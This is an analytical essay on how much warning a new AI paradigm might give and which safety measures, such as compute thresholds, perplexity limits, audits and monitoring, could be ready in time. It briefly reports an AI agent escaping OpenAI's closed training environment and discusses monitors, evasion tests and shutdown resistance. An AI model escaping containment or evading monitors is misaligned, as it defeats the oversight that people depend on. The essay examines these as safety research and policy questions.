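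A system that learned mainly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did, would also be a new paradigm, because it would not begin by imitating human text. ARC-AGI-3 is a natural test for such a system, since it measures how many actions a player needs to master an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's set-up, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. A challenger would have to beat that result or succeed at tasks that are less clearly defined. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

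These weak results are only mildly reassuring, since Byrnes expects the method that matters to look unimpressive until late.

### What outsiders can see

Developers learn about a method before anyone else. Some OpenAI staff had at least ten months' notice of the company's first reasoning model, while outsiders who were not convinced by the first press report had two months.

Suppose a challenger's performance relative to the incumbent doubles three times a year. If its developers notice it when it is behind by a factor of 64, they have two years of warning before it catches up. If they publish when it is behind by a factor of two, everyone else has four months. If they publish after the crossover, the public has no warning and sees a jump, even though progress inside the laboratory was smooth.

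Secrecy is already common among the challengers. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that some partners and suppliers of world-model companies do not know exactly what those companies are building, and suggests that the companies fear competitors would copy them. Chen and colleagues mention another team's design whose savings grow with scale, but outsiders cannot repeat the test because the design and data are private.

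Outside evaluators can give the public back some of the warning it has lost. ARC Prize could expose the weakness in HRM's case because Sapient had published its code. ARC Prize's rules for checking such systems require open code, a cost below $10,000 and a run of under 12 hours, so they would not cover a secret method that needs a data centre. With GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize could confirm the score but could not see the reasoning the model carried from one request to the next.

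METR had much deeper access at Anthropic, but because of the redactions, readers had to take its explanation of the faster progress largely on trust. An evaluator in that position can warn people that something has changed without revealing the method, but the warning won't be enough for them to work out whether their safety measures would still work.

### Warnings that specialists ignore

A warning is useful only if people act on it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published evidence that LLMs improved predictably with more compute, and the company built GPT-3 the same year. Until then, most language programs had been built for a single task, so a general-purpose LLM was a rival method, and many specialists were slow to take it seriously.

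One of them, Nicholas Carlini, looked back in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) at talks he had given between about 2018 and 2021 and found that he had been clearly wrong. He was studying LLMs at the time but saw them as toys that might help with particular jobs such as translation. GPT-3 did not change his mind, and neither did PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes. His reaction was "tell me when it can do something useful". PaLM came out in 2022, so he disregarded at least two years of public evidence.

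Carlini was once fairly certain that a program trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now advises people who believe in a limit to write down a specific result that would prove them wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's staff did something similar by guessing that AI would keep needing more actions than people to learn a new game. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer, and the staff reported that their guess had failed.

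## Which preparations fit a warning of years, months or none

Even someone who acts on a warning at once can run out of time. A safety measure helps only if people can finish it before the new method overtakes LLMs, or if it is already in place. When a measure takes *L* years to prepare and the warning lasts *W* years, work has to begin *S* years before anyone recognises the challenger:

$$S = L - W$$

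If *S* is negative, the work can wait for the warning. A technique that takes four and a half years to develop can wait if the warning lasts five. With one year of warning, researchers have to start three and a half years before anybody knows the challenger matters. With a few weeks of warning, they have to do almost all the work in advance.

### How long measures take to prepare

Companies can change their own plans fastest. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too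 Fast*). A pause can start the day managers order it, but Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match its developers') and the security of its weights (the numbers that training produces).

New tests take months to develop. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, took four months from its call for contributions in September 2024 to publication. ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025 and launched it in March 2026. Applying an existing test is quicker. For example, ARC Prize published its analysis of HRM within two months of Sapient's announcement.

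Safety techniques vary more in how long they take to reach use. In early 2025 Anthropic described a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons such as nerve agents, and it put a version into use that May. But the filter was a language model trained with familiar methods. Learning from human preferences, in which people choose the better of two outputs and training reinforces their choices, took much longer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in June 2017, and OpenAI made models trained this way its default in January 2022.

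Laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, three years and nine months after ChatGPT's release. California's law on frontier AI took just under a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its entry into force, or almost two years counting an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

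| Measure | Example | Time taken | Shortest warning that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pause | OpenAI, 2026 | Can start at once | A few weeks |
| Existing test on a new system | HRM, 2025 | Under 2 months | One year |
| New test | Humanity's Last Exam; ARC-AGI-3 | 4 months; 8 months | One year |
| Adapted safety technique | Anthropic's filter, 2025 | About 4 months | One year |
| State law | California, 2025–26 | 1 to 2 years | One year at best |
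| New safety technique | Human preferences, 2017–22 | 4½ years | Five years |
| European law | AI Act, 2021–26 | More than 5 years | None of the three |

None of the six changes of method in AI since 2010 gave four and a half years of warning, even on the most generous reading, so work on a technique as slow to develop as learning from human preferences would have had to start before the warning came. The examples are only a rough guide to how long such work takes. Nobody treated learning from human preferences as an emergency, and the work might have gone faster with more money. The examples also leave out failures, since every technique in the table succeeded and some safety research never produces anything usable.

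Developers could also lengthen the warning by slowing down. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that this would work only if one group were far ahead and kept its methods secret, so that it could spend its lead on careful testing. He thinks slowing down would gain months at best. OpenAI makes the related argument that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind competitors.

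### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Because the arrival date of powerful AI is uncertain, Google DeepMind prefers measures it could put into use quickly whenever they became necessary, which Shah and colleagues call an "anytime" approach. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into how developers already train and run models. They accept that some other approaches could offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time.

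A measure that can be deployed at any time may still not work on AI built by a new method. A filter trained to read an LLM's requests and answers could be added to a new LLM within weeks, but might be useless for a system that acts without producing text. Google DeepMind has chosen measures that fit current training, which lets it move faster if LLMs remain the main route but leaves it somewhat less protected if they don't.

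The approach can also handle surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Shah and colleagues plan for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, so a very large jump would produce abilities they had not prepared for. Frequent surprises would leave too little time to repair one safeguard before the next failed, and a general surprise could defeat many safeguards at once.

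AlphaFold's jump in 2018 and 2020 was large but narrow, and a safety team working on other systems could have carried on almost unaffected. Reasoning models were a harder case, because the same training improved mathematics, coding and planning, though it barely improved personal writing. Byrnes forecasts a method that goes from niche uses to superintelligence within two years, which would break the conditions on both size and generality. In the extreme case where AI goes in one step from chatbots to replacing all human economic activity, Shah and colleagues think developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

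### Which safety work survives a change of method

Reading a model's written reasoning is among the least transferable methods, and it may not last even for LLMs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the main current ways of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and he gives a successor to reasoning monitors as an example of what developers should achieve before going further (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

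Methods that examine the numbers inside a network transfer more easily to new architectures, but they still need rework. In early work of this kind, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how detectors for edges and curves in image-recognition networks combine into detectors for objects. When they moved to transformers, they needed a new mathematical description of attention, which they published in December 2021, four and a half years after the transformer appeared. The general approach carried over, but most of the detailed findings did not. The same might happen with a successor built from neural networks. If the successor were some other kind of program, researchers would have to redo much more of the work.

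Learning from human preferences has already remained useful through one paradigm change. Researchers first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later applied it to LLMs. It needs only outputs that a person can compare and a system that training can adjust. It is less useful when people can't tell which output is better, which becomes more likely as AI grows more capable.

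Security depends even less on the method. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting its access to files and networks and monitoring it constantly. These controls apply to any program, though the escape at OpenAI suggests that they can fail against today's LLMs. Shah and colleagues also recommend using AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which would help against attacks by any kind of AI.

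Protecting weights from theft would help less if training with the next method were cheap. Someone who steals an LLM's weights avoids paying for a huge training run. If a few chips could train the new system, a thief would need only the design, which might be short enough to describe in an email.

Existing capability tests would carry over to a new paradigm if its systems can take them. But Byrnes expects systems in the next paradigm to keep learning after their initial training. Such a system might fail a test because it did not yet understand the subject, then work it out a week later. Evaluators would have to keep testing it throughout its use, not just once before release.

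Incident reporting works for any AI method if the people involved recognise an incident and survive it. But it gives no protection before the first incident, and a small team outside the large companies may have nobody to report to.

Outside audits could reach further. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and follow three quantities:

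- how much of the company's AI research AI itself carries out;
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents;
- how the company divides its compute.

The last of these is the most useful for spotting a new paradigm. If those figures listed projects separately, they would clearly show a developer raising an unfamiliar method's share of compute from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent, though nobody would notice the method while its share was still 0.01 per cent.

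Such auditors might not be able to tell the public about the design of a new paradigm. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment, it explained that the information was confidential and could help other developers move faster, which would also be true of a new paradigm's design. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on it.

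General theory depends least on any particular design. A proof that a certain kind of goal makes a system resist being switched off could apply to LLMs and to whatever replaces them. But a theory broad enough to cover every method may be little help in building a safe version of any one of them. Shah and colleagues' doubt about whether such a theory will be ready in time is also serious.

AI could speed up all this research, as Shah and colleagues expect. Byrnes has no objection to help from LLMs, but he thinks help from the next paradigm would come too late. He argues that by the time such an AI could contribute to alignment research, people could more easily use it to invent superintelligence, which would need only a little more refinement, while alignment would still need difficult new concepts. This argument depends on his view that a working version of the new paradigm would already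 be close to superintelligence. If AI built on it instead spent several years at the level of an ordinary researcher, it could do useful safety work during that time.

### Rules based on training compute

Current laws identify powerful models largely by training compute. The European AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later training as well as the original run. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and officials can check the estimates against records of chips and electricity. The thresholds also exempt small developers from rules meant for the largest ones.

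Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm would need about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²² operations. That is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. It is also a fifth of the 10²³ operations that the European Commission's guidelines use as a first indication that a model is general-purpose. Lowering the thresholds to 10²² operations would not solve the problem, because they would then cover so many harmless models, including some that university groups train for a few thousand dollars, that officials could not examine them all.

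The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds such as its test results or number of users. But officials would first have to know that the model existed, and an unreleased model would have no users. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AMI, LeCun's world-model company, raised twice that amount before it had a mature product to sell, so it could avoid those duties for years.

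Compute thresholds are becoming less reliable for LLMs too. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. One such plan relied on governments watching every cluster large enough to use better algorithms, so that researchers could publish those algorithms safely. If a leading model needs less compute than expected, dangerous clusters may be too small for governments to notice. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covers most of the models, not all, and that the largest may still have used more. Even so, a threshold that catches only a company's largest models will miss some of its important ones.

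Some proposals for an international agreement would restrict dangerous research as well as compute. In principle, that could cover a new method that needs little compute. Byrnes considers it hopeless in practice, because the work consists of researchers experimenting with toy models and publishing the results.

### Limits based on predicting text

OpenAI proposed a different yardstick in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it for shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safeguards improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each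 limit.

The measure comes from the probabilities that a model gives to real text. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *n* tokens, $\ell$, is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\ell}$$

The loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when a model predicts better. OpenAI's own score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and has since dropped below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, its newest models give the correct token about a fifth more probability on average. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

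A perplexity limit would close one gap in compute thresholds. If a developer found a way to train an equally good text predictor with a hundredth of the compute, the model would stay below a compute threshold but still reach the perplexity limit. This would be true whether people or AI systems had discovered the method.

Pachocki's case depends on the premise that modern AI relies mostly on abilities learned by predicting, or equivalently compressing, a very large body of data. A world model that predicts a robot's surroundings, or a system that learns only from its own experience, may have no text perplexity to measure. Text diffusion models produce text, but a developer could stay within a perplexity limit by scoring them with the older method, which underrates them.

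Loss is hard to compare even between ordinary LLMs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 1,000, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0 and one that splits it into 1,300 has 0.77, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would correct this, if developers also used the same text.

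Perplexity has already failed to reflect one change of method. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that period OpenAI's progress came mostly from reasoning and other training after the text-prediction stage. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have restricted any of that progress.

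Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

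| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates a model's minimum ability but not its maximum. He also worries that a loss limit would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe.

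Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. This combination would have caught reasoning models. It would also catch a new kind of system, though perhaps only once that system could take the tests. A small team outside the participating companies would not be audited.

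| Rule | Cheap text predictor | Costly system that does not predict text | Cheap system that does not predict text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Perplexity limit | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Capability tests | Catch it if they measure the right abilities | Catch it if it can take them | Catch it only if evaluators know about it |

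Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", not perplexity alone, which answers part of Kaplan's objection. But Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since OpenAI released previously secret data with the proposal, but developers cannot yet use the proposal to decide whether to stop a training run.

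### Whether to prepare for unknown methods

Byrnes wants researchers to develop alignment and testing procedures for the next paradigm while it is still obscure, or even before it has any uses. He estimates that it will go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence in at most two years, which is too short for a technique that takes four and a half. He thinks researchers can start now because the brain gives them something definite to study.

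Most such work could be wasted. Only one of the 19 modifications to the transformer that Zhao and colleagues retested still worked at a larger scale, and choosing a completely different method in advance is probably harder. A safety team that spent five years on brain-like AI would have produced little of use if the next paradigm turned out to be a world model of another kind, or if LLMs kept their lead.

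Shah and colleagues argue for concentrating on current systems. They also believe in preparing before danger is evident, but they start with risks where they can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, and leave more speculative ones for later. Researchers can test a safeguard on an LLM today and find out whether it works. LLMs are already causing trouble, such as the escape at OpenAI, and anyone who moves to hypothetical systems leaves fewer people to deal with it. Byrnes does not want everyone to move either, and he encourages planning for the possibility that LLMs reach superintelligence after all.

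The best argument for some early work is that few people do it. If 95 of every 100 safety researchers work on the assumption that LLMs will lead to superintelligence, moving five of them would reduce that effort by about 5 per cent and double the effort on alternatives. Moving fifty would cut that effort by more than half, so this argument doesn't support a shift that large.

Early work can also spread dangerous ideas. To make brain-like AI safe, researchers have to understand how it would learn, and a good enough explanation would help others build it. Byrnes hopes that attempts to build it keep failing until there is a better safety plan. Once somebody succeeds, he thinks many groups will race to improve the method if it becomes public, leaving less time to prepare. If it stays secret, outside evaluators and most safety researchers will be unable to prepare for it.

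Public campaigns against LLMs carry a similar risk. Byrnes complains that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful often describe their work as a route to more controllable or robust AI, and can present themselves as allies of the campaigners. If a government restricted LLMs and funded these alternatives because they seemed safer, it could bring the next paradigm closer.
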